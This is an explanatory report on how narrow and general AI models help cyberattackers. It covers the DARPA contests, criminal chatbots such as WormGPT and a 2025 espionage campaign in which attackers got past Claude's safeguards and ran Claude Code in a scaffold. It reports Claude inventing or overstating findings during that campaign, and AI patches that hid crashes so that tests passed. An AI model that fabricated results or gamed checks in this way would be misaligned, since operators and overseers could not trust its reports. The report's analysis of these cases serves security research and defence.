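# General and narrow AI models in cyberattacks: what each lets attackers automate, and how the ability spreads

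## What "general" and "narrow" mean, and how cyber ability is measured

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, damage or take data from a computer system without its owner's permission. Attackers have long automated parts of their work with ordinary software, and in the 2020s they also began to use artificial intelligence. Some AI systems do a single security job, such as searching code for flaws. Others are general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write code, make plans and operate other programs.

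If doing only one thing limits what an attacker can do with a model, developers could publish narrow security tools with little worry and save their caution for general models. Otherwise, a model's breadth is a poor guide to its danger. The evidence comes from hacking contests, criminal products, government tests, an experiment on people and a deliberate gap in one developer's training data. "Narrow" means something different in nearly every case.

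In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines narrow AI as AI "deliberately trained to do a particular task or small set of tasks", which needs retraining for anything new. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, uses "general-purpose" for models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. Aguirre lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as narrow, but the report lists its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because biologists can adapt such models to many other jobs.

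### Five things people call narrow

In security the word is looser still. It covers at least five arrangements:

1. A system built from scratch for one task, with no general model underneath. The machines that competed in 2016 in a hacking contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, are the test case.
2. A general model with extra security training. Developers call this fine-tuning: they take a finished model and train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The small and specialised security models that now compete with the largest general ones test how far it goes.
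3. A general model sold for one use. The chatbots that criminals sell to other criminals belong here, and the narrowness may be no more than a product name.
4. A general model inside a scaffold that sets it one small task. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up its work and checks its results. DARPA's second contest, in 2025, tested this arrangement, and an espionage campaign of the same year showed attackers using it.
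5. A general model with one subject left out of its training. Such a model is broad everywhere except in one place. The Chinese models Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro are the test case for removing cyber material.

These differ in where the limit is, and so in how much work it takes to get around it. A program built from scratch to find flaws in code cannot write a fraudulent email, but a general model in a scaffold can as soon as someone gives it a different job. With data removal, it is an open question whether a later user can restore the missing knowledge.

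The first two kinds also differ in who can make them. Golden Gate Institute's *AI Capability Levels*, an analysis from 2024 and 2025, predicted that special-purpose models would be harder to develop than adapted general ones because the developer has to start from scratch. If nobody published such a model, only states able to build their own would have it. Fine-tuning a general model is easier, and the analysis estimated that about a thousand sample tasks might often be enough.

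Whether an outsider can fine-tune a model depends on access to its weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains the difference between open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it only through an interface the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban accounts and withdraw the model. A developer that releases the weights permanently loses those options, and users can often undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests.

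Open weights are therefore a main route of diffusion, the spread of an ability from the few who first have it to many others. Bengio and colleagues point to another route, distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can pass on abilities even from closed models.

### The stages of an attack

Security teams describe an intrusion as an attack chain, a sequence of stages in which each depends on the ones before. The best-known version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses these stages to sort what AI can do for an attacker.

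In reconnaissance, the attacker picks a target and learns about its people and machines. Weaponization means preparing the malicious code or message, and delivery means getting it to the target. In exploitation, the attacker takes advantage of a flaw. Installation gives the attacker a lasting foothold, and command and control is the channel for steering the captured machines from outside. The last stage, "actions on objectives", is the purpose of the attack, such as copying files or locking them for ransom.

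Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and their examples span the attack chain. People used AI to research a target's staff, make fraudulent business emails more persuasive and find sensitive documents in large stores of data. A tool that only finds software flaws would not have helped with any of these tasks.

News reports often use "vulnerability" and "exploit" interchangeably. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone make it behave in ways its owner did not permit. An exploit is a working use of that flaw. Finding a vulnerability and making an exploit are separate skills. A person can see that a program mishandles a certain kind of input and still be far from able to use the mistake. So you can't infer how many attacks a model could carry out from the number of vulnerabilities it has found.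 Defenders also want to know about these vulnerabilities so they can repair them.

The Golden Gate Institute's analysis distinguishes two kinds of skill used in an attack. Finding a flaw or building an exploit takes narrow technical skill, with a definite goal and a clear test of success. Choosing whom to extort, keeping up a conversation with a victim or laundering the proceeds takes what the analysis calls broad agentic skill, because the work is open-ended and success is harder to define. The analysis predicted that some attacks would need a general agent to run the whole operation and hand particular steps to specialised tools. It also stated, in May 2025, that agents reliable enough to matter for cybersecurity did not yet exist, but that is now out of date.

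### What one stage is worth

An invented example shows why breadth might matter. Suppose a job takes an expert 20 hours, and a quarter of that time goes to one stage. A narrow tool that does that stage perfectly saves the expert 5 hours, leaving 15. A general system that cuts the time for every stage by 90% leaves the expert with 2 hours of work.

In general, if a stage takes a share *s* of a job of *T* hours, and a tool removes a fraction *r* of that stage, the time left is

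$$T(1 - rs).$$

However good the tool becomes, *r* cannot exceed 1, so the saving cannot exceed the stage's share. A one-stage tool could match the general system only if its stage took at least 18 of the 20 hours. In computer engineering, Amdahl's law sets the same limit on the gain from speeding up one part of a process.

Much of the general system's apparent advantage in this comparison comes from covering the whole chain. Seven narrow tools, one for each stage and each removing 90% of the work in its stage, would also leave 2 hours of work, plus the labour of carrying results from one tool to the next. If each of the six handovers took half an hour, the total would be 5 hours, which is worse than 2 but far better than 15. A single general model covers the whole chain and can also do the handovers.

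The arithmetic also assumes that the stages run one after another, that the AI's work needs no checking or repair, and that an hour of work at one stage is equivalent to an hour at any other. The last assumption fails most often, because most people could not complete every stage unaided, however much time they had. For each stage, Rodriguez and colleagues therefore count the time, effort and knowledge required, and the difficulty of repeating the attack on many targets. Their standard example of a bottleneck, a stage that holds attackers up, is finding a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, which can take highly specialised analysts months.

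Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use. Suppose a hundred people want to carry out the 20-hour job, but only two of them can do the difficult quarter of it. A tool that does that quarter saves the two experts only 5 hours each, but it lets the other ninety-eight finish the job for the first time. Rodriguez and colleagues call this second effect capability uplift. A system that made the whole job ten times faster, but only for people who already knew how to do it, would leave two attackers with ten times the output, which they call throughput uplift.

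So a stage matters more than its share of the hours if few people can do it. A tool for a stage that any competent criminal can already do, or can pay someone to do, changes little even if the stage is long.

The human hours still needed for each target limit how many targets an attacker can reach. If a target takes 2 hours instead of 20, the attacker can reach ten in the time one used to take. If no human work is needed, the limit becomes the price of computing, which is why Bengio and colleagues treat full automation as a separate threshold and not just a further saving of time.

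### How AISI tests models

AISI has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. It uses two kinds of test, which correspond roughly to a single stage of an attack and to many stages.

The first is a suite of what AISI calls narrow cyber tasks. "Narrow" here describes the tasks, and the models tested are mostly general. Each task is a self-contained capture-the-flag puzzle, in which the examiners hide a string of characters in a target system and the model must retrieve it. The skills tested include finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, working out what a program does without its source code (reverse engineering), attacking websites and breaking weak cryptography.

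For comparisons over time AISI uses 70 of its 96 tasks, at four levels of difficulty:

| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

AISI also gives every task a length, which is the time a human expert would need to complete it. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures to calculate a time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds a given share of the time, such as 80%. The method is weakest for long tasks, because only six would take an expert eight hours or more and the longest takes twelve.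 The best models of 2026 are therefore close to exceeding what the tasks can measure.

The second kind of test is the cyber range, a simulated network on which a model must carry out a whole multi-step attack by itself. In his talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Mahmoud Ghanem of AISI (2025) gave the reasons for building ranges: capture-the-flag puzzles were too simple and too unlike real networks, and they left out the monitoring a real defender would have.

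The range that matters most for comparing models is "The Last Ones". It simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, spread over 4 subnets (separate sections of the network) and about 20 hosts (individual machines). AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model typically gets ten attempts, and AISI records how many steps it completes and how often it reaches the end. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it can choose a victim or break in. The range also has no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI says it is adding active defences to its tests.

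Twenty hours is also short for a cyberattack. Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, says in *Introducing SOLVE+* that a full offensive operation takes an expert weeks or months. It also mentions a swarm of autonomous agents that kept up an intrusion for several days.

A model can score well on single tasks and still do poorly on a cyber range, so task scores are a poor substitute for range results. In *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular describes models that write code or analyse networks well but fail when they have to sequence such tasks or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate operational risk. The opposite conclusion seems more natural for the models it describes, because their task scores would make them look more dangerous than they are.

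A model that stalls at step 11 of a range may lack the hacking skill for step 12, or it may have lost track of a long job. AISI acknowledges that its step counts cannot distinguish the two. This makes narrow and general models harder to compare, since more security training might fix the first problem but would do much less for the second.

Neither kind of test involves a human user. Measuring uplift, or how much an AI system helps a person, takes an experiment in which some people have the system and others do not, and such experiments are slower and rarer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluators had concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and had neglected how well models avoid detection or keep access to a system once inside. Published scores are therefore most informative about exploitation, the stage of an attack where a narrow tool is most plausible.

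### Where the claim that narrow AI is safer comes from

The idea that narrow AI systems are safer than general ones developed outside cybersecurity. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argued that developers could reach very high levels of ability through a growing collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, without ever needing a single agent that pursues its own goals. He argued that the collection would be as capable as any general agent, and that it would be safer because people could test, watch and replace its parts separately.

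Aguirre's version is based on three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants to stop systems that combine all three at a high level and instead build what he calls Tool AI, whose risks he says "we can govern". Part of his reasoning is that narrow AI, like ordinary software, has a predictable range. A chess program may find a move that nobody foresaw, but it will still only play chess. Tool AI does not have to be strictly narrow, however, because his definition allows general-purpose models as components if people keep guaranteed control.

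Both arguments are mainly about a system that escapes its operators' control. They are reasonable on that subject, but much less reassuring when the operator is malicious. An attacker would want a program that predictably writes exploits and does nothing else. Drexler acknowledged in one short section of his report that AI services could "empower bad actors", and he hoped that other services would help detect and defend against them.

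The rival position, that a narrow tool may be enough in security, has no founding text, but several arguments support it. The bottleneck argument is one. Another is that human attackers can supply the general ability a narrow tool lacks. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that people working with AI still ran most operations, setting the strategy and breaking the work into pieces that a model could handle. Their report also includes a cautionary example from chemistry, in which researchers took a narrow tool designed to make molecules less toxic and, with trivial changes, used it to make them more toxic.

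The two positions differ on the rest of the chain. A tool for the one scarce stage is nearly as useful as a general model if an attacker can hire, buy or download everything else. But if the ordinary stages still take weeks of skilled people's time, most of the 20 hours remains even with the narrow tool.

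## Automated hacking before and after language models: the DARPA contests of 2016 and 2025

DARPA has held two contests in which machines had to find and repair software flaws without human help. Teams built their entries for the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016 before language models could write useful code. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams could use general-purpose models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The two contests are the closest thing cybersecurity has to a before-and-after test of what general-purpose models add, although DARPA also changed the software, the rules and the kind of proof it required.

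### What the 2016 machines did

DARPA (2016) billed the Cyber Grand Challenge as the first hacking tournament played entirely by machines. More than 100 teams entered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas. Each finalist had built a "cyber reasoning system", which was narrow in that it did not rely on a general model. Without human help once play began, each system had to find flaws in programs that nobody had analysed before, prove those flaws with exploits that worked against the other machines, and patch its own copies.

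The final lasted more than 95 rounds, according to Brumley's *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018). Machines lost points for patches that broke a program or slowed it down, and the organisers gave every patch to the opposing machines, which could copy it or look for a way around it.

The machines relied on two conventional techniques. Fuzzing runs a program repeatedly on altered inputs until it crashes. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and solves equations to find a value that takes the program down a chosen path. Brumley's company, ForAllSecure, built the winning machine, Mayhem. It found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing and 33% by symbolic execution. The techniques depended on each other more than these figures show, because symbolic execution often reached a promising part of the code and the fuzzer then found the bug there.

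Turning a crash into an exploit was harder. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) describes the third-placed machine, also called Mechanical Phish, which had a fixed list of crash types and a few ready-made methods for each. The machine exploited 15 of the 82 programs, more than any rival. The team blamed some of the failures on errors in its code, but it also blamed the approach. Human experts often steer a program into a convenient state before triggering a flaw, which the machine could not do.

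Mayhem won the $2 million first prize with 270,042 points, against 262,036 for Xandra and 254,452 for Mechanical Phish, according to Communications of the ACM. These scores are a poor measure of hacking skill. Mayhem broke down halfway through and stopped finding new exploits, but still won because doing nothing was a good strategy. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues later calculated that a machine that never attacked or patched would have come third.

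### Against people

Mayhem then played in the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, the hacker convention that opened the next day. The organisers had copied the Cyber Grand Challenge's format so that a machine could take part, which favoured Mayhem, but it still came last of 15 teams. Mike Walker, DARPA's programme manager, had predicted that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking". LegitBS (2016), the group that ran the contest, reported scores of 72,047 for Mayhem, 73,368 for the team just above it and 113,555 for the winners.

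Mayhem finished last, but it was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. Brumley recalls that it exploited a suspicious line of code that his university's own team could not work out how to use. He thinks it lacked intuition about where to look and the creativity to invent new kinds of attack. A machine of this sort looks only for the flaws its makers programmed it to find.

Mechanical Phish did better at DEF CON because its makers had also qualified and ran it alongside their own play. It monitored how they used each program and took their inputs as starting points. More than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from the machine building on the human players' inputs.

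### Why the systems did not carry over to ordinary software

The 2016 machines worked on programs written for DECREE, an operating system DARPA had created for the contest. LegitBS's *What is DECREE?* (2016) describes it as "designed to be less useful for general-purpose computing". A program on DECREE could make only seven kinds of request to the operating system. Linux has more than 300, and symbolic execution needs a hand-built model of each one the program uses. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compared the contest to DARPA's first race for self-driving cars, which was held in a desert. They expected the machines to struggle with real software, as those cars would have struggled in a city.

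*The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* (Goodman and Dinaburg, 2018) describes how Trail of Bits tried to use Cyberdyne, its system that had found bugs for one of the finalists, on Linux programs. Adapting Cyberdyne to Linux looked like too much work, so the engineers adapted the programs to DECREE instead. For that they needed the source code, which the contest had never required, and someone had to study each program and write small pieces of software to exercise its functions. In August 2016 Cyberdyne audited zlib, a compression library that almost every connected device uses. It found no memory-safety flaws, as the engineers expected of such well-inspected code.

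The underlying techniques carried over to real software better than the contest machines did. Before the contest, Brumley's group had run an earlier version of Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian Linux. It found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that would open a command shell. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* describes how, after the contest, an engineer used Mayhem to find more than ten bugs in objdump, a standard programmers' tool that others had already fuzzed heavily. So narrow systems could work at scale on the kinds of real program and flaw that suited them well before language models.

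### Two narrow attack tools of the same period

Seymour and Tully (2016), in *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, built SNAP_R to write phishing messages and send them to Twitter users. Each post was on a subject the target cared about and included a link of the kind a phisher would use. In tests on 90 users, it succeeded between 30% and 66% of the time. Other researchers had reported 5–14% for bulk phishing and 45% for targeted messages written by hand, though comparisons across separate studies are rough. SNAP_R automated the research on each target as well as the writing and delivery, but nothing after the click. It also relied on Twitter users being used to broken English.

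*PassGAN* (Hitaj and Ateniese, 2017) trained a neural network on leaked passwords until it could produce plausible new ones. Adding its guesses to those of HashCat, the standard rule-based tool, matched 51–73% more passwords than HashCat alone, but took many more guesses. Newer models are much better. With 100 million guesses, the model in *PassGPT+* (2026) recovered 22.5% of a test set, compared with 6.7% for PassGAN. Both models only guess passwords, so an attacker still has to steal the scrambled passwords first and then find a use for the ones the tool recovers.

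These two tools were typical of their time. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) cites a survey of offensive AI from just before ChatGPT that concluded AI mainly helped with the early stages of an attack. Nobody could yet build an agent that could continue without human supervision.

### The 2025 contest

For the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA dropped the artificial operating system. The final used real open-source software written in C and Java, including the network analyser Wireshark and programs that handle medical data. The organisers planted flaws in the software, mostly modelled on historical ones. Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help.

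DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports these totals for all seven systems together:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 (68%) |
| Real, unplanted flaws found | 18 |
| Real flaws patched | 11 |
| Average cost per task | about $152 |

DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it. At the semifinal a year earlier, the competing systems found 22 planted flaws, patched 15, and found one real bug, in the database program SQLite (DARPA, 2024).

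The $152 is the cost per task, not per flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful submission, which can be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, a verdict on a security alert or a bundle of linked findings. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws they found, planted and real. Much of that money went on several teams finding the same flaw. Even $5,000 is well within the range of rewards that companies pay human bug hunters.

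### Which parts the models did

Only $82,000 of the $359,000 went on language models. The rest paid for ordinary computing, much of it for fuzzing. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the code of all seven systems and the contest's records. Their group includes organisers and members of the winning team, so they know the systems well but are not outsiders. They describe roughly this division of labour:

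| Job | Conventional program analysis | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Fuzzing, and scanners that flag suspicious code | Reading the code and picking out likely flaws |
| Proving it | Trying altered inputs until the program crashes | Working out what input the program expects and writing one that reaches the flaw |
| Patching it | Crash reports and code indexes that help locate the fault | Diagnosing the cause and writing the repair |
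| Checking the patch | Rebuilding the program, repeating the crash and running the project's tests | In some systems, judging whether the repair is sound |

The teams relied on the models to different degrees. Trail of Bits, which came second, broke the work into small fixed steps and used mid-priced models only where traditional tools fell short. Theori, which came third, let its models run as much of the process as possible. Team Atlanta won by combining many independent methods, including eight different patching agents. Two other teams relied on fuzzing to find flaws and used the models for supporting tasks, such as writing starting inputs for the fuzzer.

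To see what the language models added, Zhang and colleagues ran fuzzing by itself on the planted flaws under laboratory conditions. It triggered 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java programs tend to expect more structured input, such as a valid document, and random changes rarely produce valid input of this kind. A language model can read the code, work out the format and write an input that fits.

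The contest systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, 14 of them in Java. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system knew which lines of code had recently changed, so the model had only a small part of the code to search. Models did badly when they had to carry out a long calculation without error, such as for flaws hidden behind several steps of encryption.

Nobody reran the systems without the language models, so crediting the models is an inference, though a reasonable one. Three teams had added little to basic fuzzing except language models, and all three found several flaws that fuzzing alone did not.

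General models mattered most in patching, since every team used them to write repairs, but they also needed the most supervision there. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, a description of each crash and asked for a fix. For 53 of the 63 flaws, it produced patches that passed every automatic check, but human experts rejected 20 of those patches. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others broke something the tests did not cover. Team Atlanta's system, which had more checks around its models, got about 16% of its patches wrong.

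As in 2016, the final scores were a poor measure of technical ability. Team Atlanta finished with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits's 219.4, mainly because its system kept running. Two of its closest rivals stalled partway through, probably because compiling Wireshark filled about a terabyte of disk. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

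### How far the comparison goes

General models widened the range of software and tasks that one system could handle. The 2016 machines analysed small programs written for a toy operating system, and engineers who adapted one of the machines to Linux had to do extra work for every new program. In 2025, a single system could analyse two dozen real projects in two programming languages. It also did tasks that had no counterpart in 2016, such as judging whether a security alert was genuine, which one team's system did correctly in 10 of 13 cases.

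Some of the widening had causes other than language models, however. The 2025 systems had the source code, while the 2016 machines saw only compiled programs. People had also already written the small test programs that connect a project to a fuzzer, and the organisers left five projects out of the scoring because those projects had no such programs. Fuzzing alone could trigger more than half of the planted flaws, so a good part of the result would have been possible without a language model.

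In the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a system could prove a flaw with an input that crashed the program, whereas the 2016 finalists had to turn crashes into working exploits and use them on an opponent. The 2025 results are therefore good evidence of how well systems find and repair flaws, but weak evidence of how well they attack with them. Neither contest tested the later stages of an intrusion.

Both contests were designed for defence, and in 2025 a patch earned up to three times as many points as a proof that the flaw existed. But attackers and defenders find flaws in the same way, and DARPA required teams to publish their systems to receive prizes. Four of the seven systems became open source on the day of the results, with the other three to follow. Zhang and colleagues list automated exploit generation among the possible misuses. On the defenders' side, Cybersecurity Dive reports that the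 finalists had found another 83 vulnerabilities in real software by March 2026, when a follow-up programme ended.

The published code is a scaffold, without the language model that was the strongest part of each system and stayed with the company that supplied it. About 94% of the teams' spending on language models went to closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Two teams fine-tuned open models for the contest, but only one used them, because prompting a commercial model was cheaper and more predictable. That judgment applied to the models of 2025, before small models in scaffolds became serious competitors in 2026.

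## What attackers have used: criminal chatbots and the 2025 espionage campaign

Attackers, like the teams in DARPA's 2025 contest, have been able to choose between specialised and general models. Since 2023, sellers on underground forums have advertised chatbots made for crime, but where researchers have identified the model inside one, it has been a general model. The more capable attackers seem to have used commercial models directly, as an espionage group did in 2025 with Anthropic's coding agent.

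### WormGPT and FraudGPT

In June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, someone using the name "Last" began selling WormGPT on an underground forum, marketed as a chatbot that would not refuse criminal requests. It cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost about €5,000 (Simonovich, 2025, *Cato CTRL Threat Research*). On 8 August, the journalist Brian Krebs named the man behind the alias, and the sellers shut the service down the same day, blaming the publicity.

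Last had built WormGPT on GPT-J, a small general model that the research group EleutherAI had released with open weights in 2021. He claimed to have fine-tuned it on data about malware. According to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the data allegedly also included accounts of exploits and phishing templates. If that is true, WormGPT was a general model with extra security training, but the claim comes from its seller. Researchers who tested WormGPT confirmed that it wrote fluent and persuasive fraudulent emails. Last advertised that it could also write malware in several programming languages.

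FraudGPT soon followed, with a longer list of advertised functions: phishing emails, malicious code and hacking tutorials. EvilGPT, DarkGPT and half a dozen others soon followed too. Advertisements are poor evidence of what criminal products can do, because disappointed buyers are unlikely to complain to the authorities.

### What was underneath the later products

Anyone could sell a chatbot under the name "WormGPT". Simonovich, a researcher at Cato Networks, got access to two from different sellers and tried to find out what they ran on. Unit 42 examined two more products in late 2025. The February issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes another, Xanthorox, whose sellers claimed to have an independent model.

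| Product | On sale or available from | Model underneath | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | June 2023 | GPT-J, perhaps with extra training | Researchers' reports; only the seller vouches for the training |
| WormGPT, second seller | October 2024 | Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI | Leaked instructions and matching technical details |
| WormGPT, third seller | February 2025 | Grok, xAI's commercial model | The chatbot's own answers and leaked instructions |
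| KawaiiGPT | July 2025 | Unknown | Its creator claims to have built it specially |
| WormGPT 4 | September 2025 | Unknown | Its sellers will not say |
| Xanthorox | By February 2026 | Commercial models | Google's analysis |

The evidence for Mixtral is stronger than for Grok. The second seller's hidden instructions named Mixtral, and the chatbot's output included details of its design that fit that model. Simonovich thought the seller had probably also fine-tuned the model, but he had no direct evidence. The third chatbot's output identified its model as Grok, but models often misidentify themselves. Simonovich still concluded that the seller had only added new instructions to xAI's paid service.

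KawaiiGPT's creator may have been exaggerating too. A weekly update to users mentioned current work involving "Grok / Claude", which the creator probably wouldn't need if KawaiiGPT ran on its own model.

In Unit 42's tests, WormGPT 4 wrote a working script to encrypt the PDF files on a Windows computer, along with a ransom note. KawaiiGPT wrote a phishing email from an imaginary bank and simple scripts for connecting to a second machine and for stealing saved emails. Unit 42 called several of these scripts rudimentary. The scripts would save a beginner some time, but each covers one step of an attack, and the user would have to do the rest.

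WormGPT 4 cost $50 a month, or $220 for permanent access including the source code. Permanent access cost less than half the price of one year's access to the original WormGPT. KawaiiGPT was free. These prices suggest that the sellers offered little that buyers could not get elsewhere.

There is little evidence of real use. The second WormGPT's channel on the messaging service Telegram had about 7,500 members, and WormGPT 4's had 571. KawaiiGPT's creator reported more than 500 registered users. Unit 42 concluded that attackers are actively using such products, but membership figures include curious people and researchers, and don't show that anyone carried out an attack.

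### Why attackers went to the general models directly

A chatbot that passes requests on to Grok can hardly be more capable than Grok, and an attacker who can get what they need from Grok directly has no reason to pay a middleman. The May issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) acknowledged the underground products but reported that both state groups and criminals kept using commercially available models. Some attackers had built elaborate systems for opening accounts in bulk and sharing them, to use the premium versions anonymously and at scale.

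Attackers also stole access to AI models, or tried to. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on keys stolen from paying customers. Another group tried to reach an unreleased Claude model by attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, but failed. In 2023 the name that sold to criminals was WormGPT, but by 2026 a third group was selling a different model as "discounted Claude" and stealing its customers' login details.

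Some attackers added specialist knowledge to a general model. Google's analysts saw attackers experimenting with a plug-in for Claude's coding agent that contains more than 85,000 past cases from WooYun, a Chinese platform for reporting vulnerabilities. The model uses these cases as a reference when it analyzes new code, so attackers don't have to train a model.

General models can also find flaws that older narrow tools tend to miss. In May 2026 Google reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown vulnerability. The exploit got past the second login check in a popular administration tool, although the attacker still needed a valid password. The flaw was a mistaken exception that the programmer had built into the rules about whom to trust. Fuzzers look for crashes, which this flaw didn't cause. A language model can read the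 code and notice that the exception contradicts the purpose of the check.

### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying operation it had detected in mid-September. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

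The attackers used Claude Code, a general coding agent, inside their own scaffold. The scaffold split each operation into small technical tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results over several days. The attackers evaded Claude's safeguards long enough to run the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's detection systems.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
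|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the networks of several targets at once | Little once it had begun |
| Exploitation | Found flaws, wrote exploits and tested them | Whether to go ahead with the attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and keys and tried them on other systems | Whether to use them on sensitive systems |
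| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take and keep |
| Record-keeping | Documented each step | Whether to pass the access to another team |

Anthropic estimates from the number, speed and pattern of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. At the busiest times, it received several requests per second. The estimate does not measure how much labour the attackers saved. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a person took two to ten minutes to review and approve the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes. If the shortest times in each example go together, and so do the longest, the person accounted for only about 3–5% of the total time. That is well below the 10–20% that Anthropic gives for people's share of the whole effort,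 perhaps because people also spent time choosing targets and running the campaign.

Neither percentage measures how long a human team would have needed for the same work, so neither can be used to estimate the time saved in the 20-hour example. Someone also had to build the scaffold first.

The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source network scanners, password crackers and database attack programs that professional security testers use. Most of their own programming went into connecting these tools to Claude. The narrow programs did much of the specialised work, while Claude ran them, read their output and chose the next step, which people would otherwise have had to do. The campaign is therefore a poor example of general AI replacing narrow software, although Claude did write exploit code where the existing tools did not fit the target.

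Claude made mistakes throughout the campaign. It overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Anthropic published none of the technical traces that security companies usually include in such a report, such as the attackers' internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints. Other companies therefore could not search their own records for the same group, and outsiders could not check the attribution to China. File fingerprints would have helped little, because legitimate testers run the same tools every day, but addresses and domains would have been useful. Anthropic had notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities,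 and its September 2026 report includes such traces for several cases. But an X user quoted in The National (2026) dismissed a later Anthropic report as more claims that "cannot be verified".

Anthropic was also reporting on its own product. Its statement that attackers can use AI to do the work of "entire teams of experienced hackers" is partly an advertisement, and the company also urged security teams to adopt AI for defence. But it admitted that its safeguards had failed for a time and that Claude had made things up, which a company inventing a story to sell Claude would probably have left out.

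The small number of successful intrusions gives little reason to think that AI made the attacks more effective, particularly as nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same 30 targets. But it isn't evidence about whether AI or people did the work. A spy agency might be happy with a handful of successes if each took only a few hours of its people's time.

Other investigators' findings support the general picture more than its dramatic parts. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suspected Chinese group using AI agents to run security tools against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform, much as in the campaign Anthropic reported. In February, though, Google had not seen any state group gain a breakthrough ability that would "fundamentally alter the threat landscape", whereas Anthropic had called its case "a fundamental shift".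 Both companies could be right about the facts, since the attackers used familiar techniques but had AI carry them out.

### From single tasks to whole operations

GTG-1002 was unusual for its time. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it for lateral movement, or moving between machines inside a victim's network. Four in five had misused Claude Code, the agent GTG-1002 used, so most of these people had a tool that could work across the whole attack chain, but they used it mainly to prepare for attacks.

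The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to how dangerous they were. GTG-1002 used 30, more than the median account's 16 but fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in danger to GTG-1002's scaffold, which let Claude carry out one technique after another without waiting for a person.

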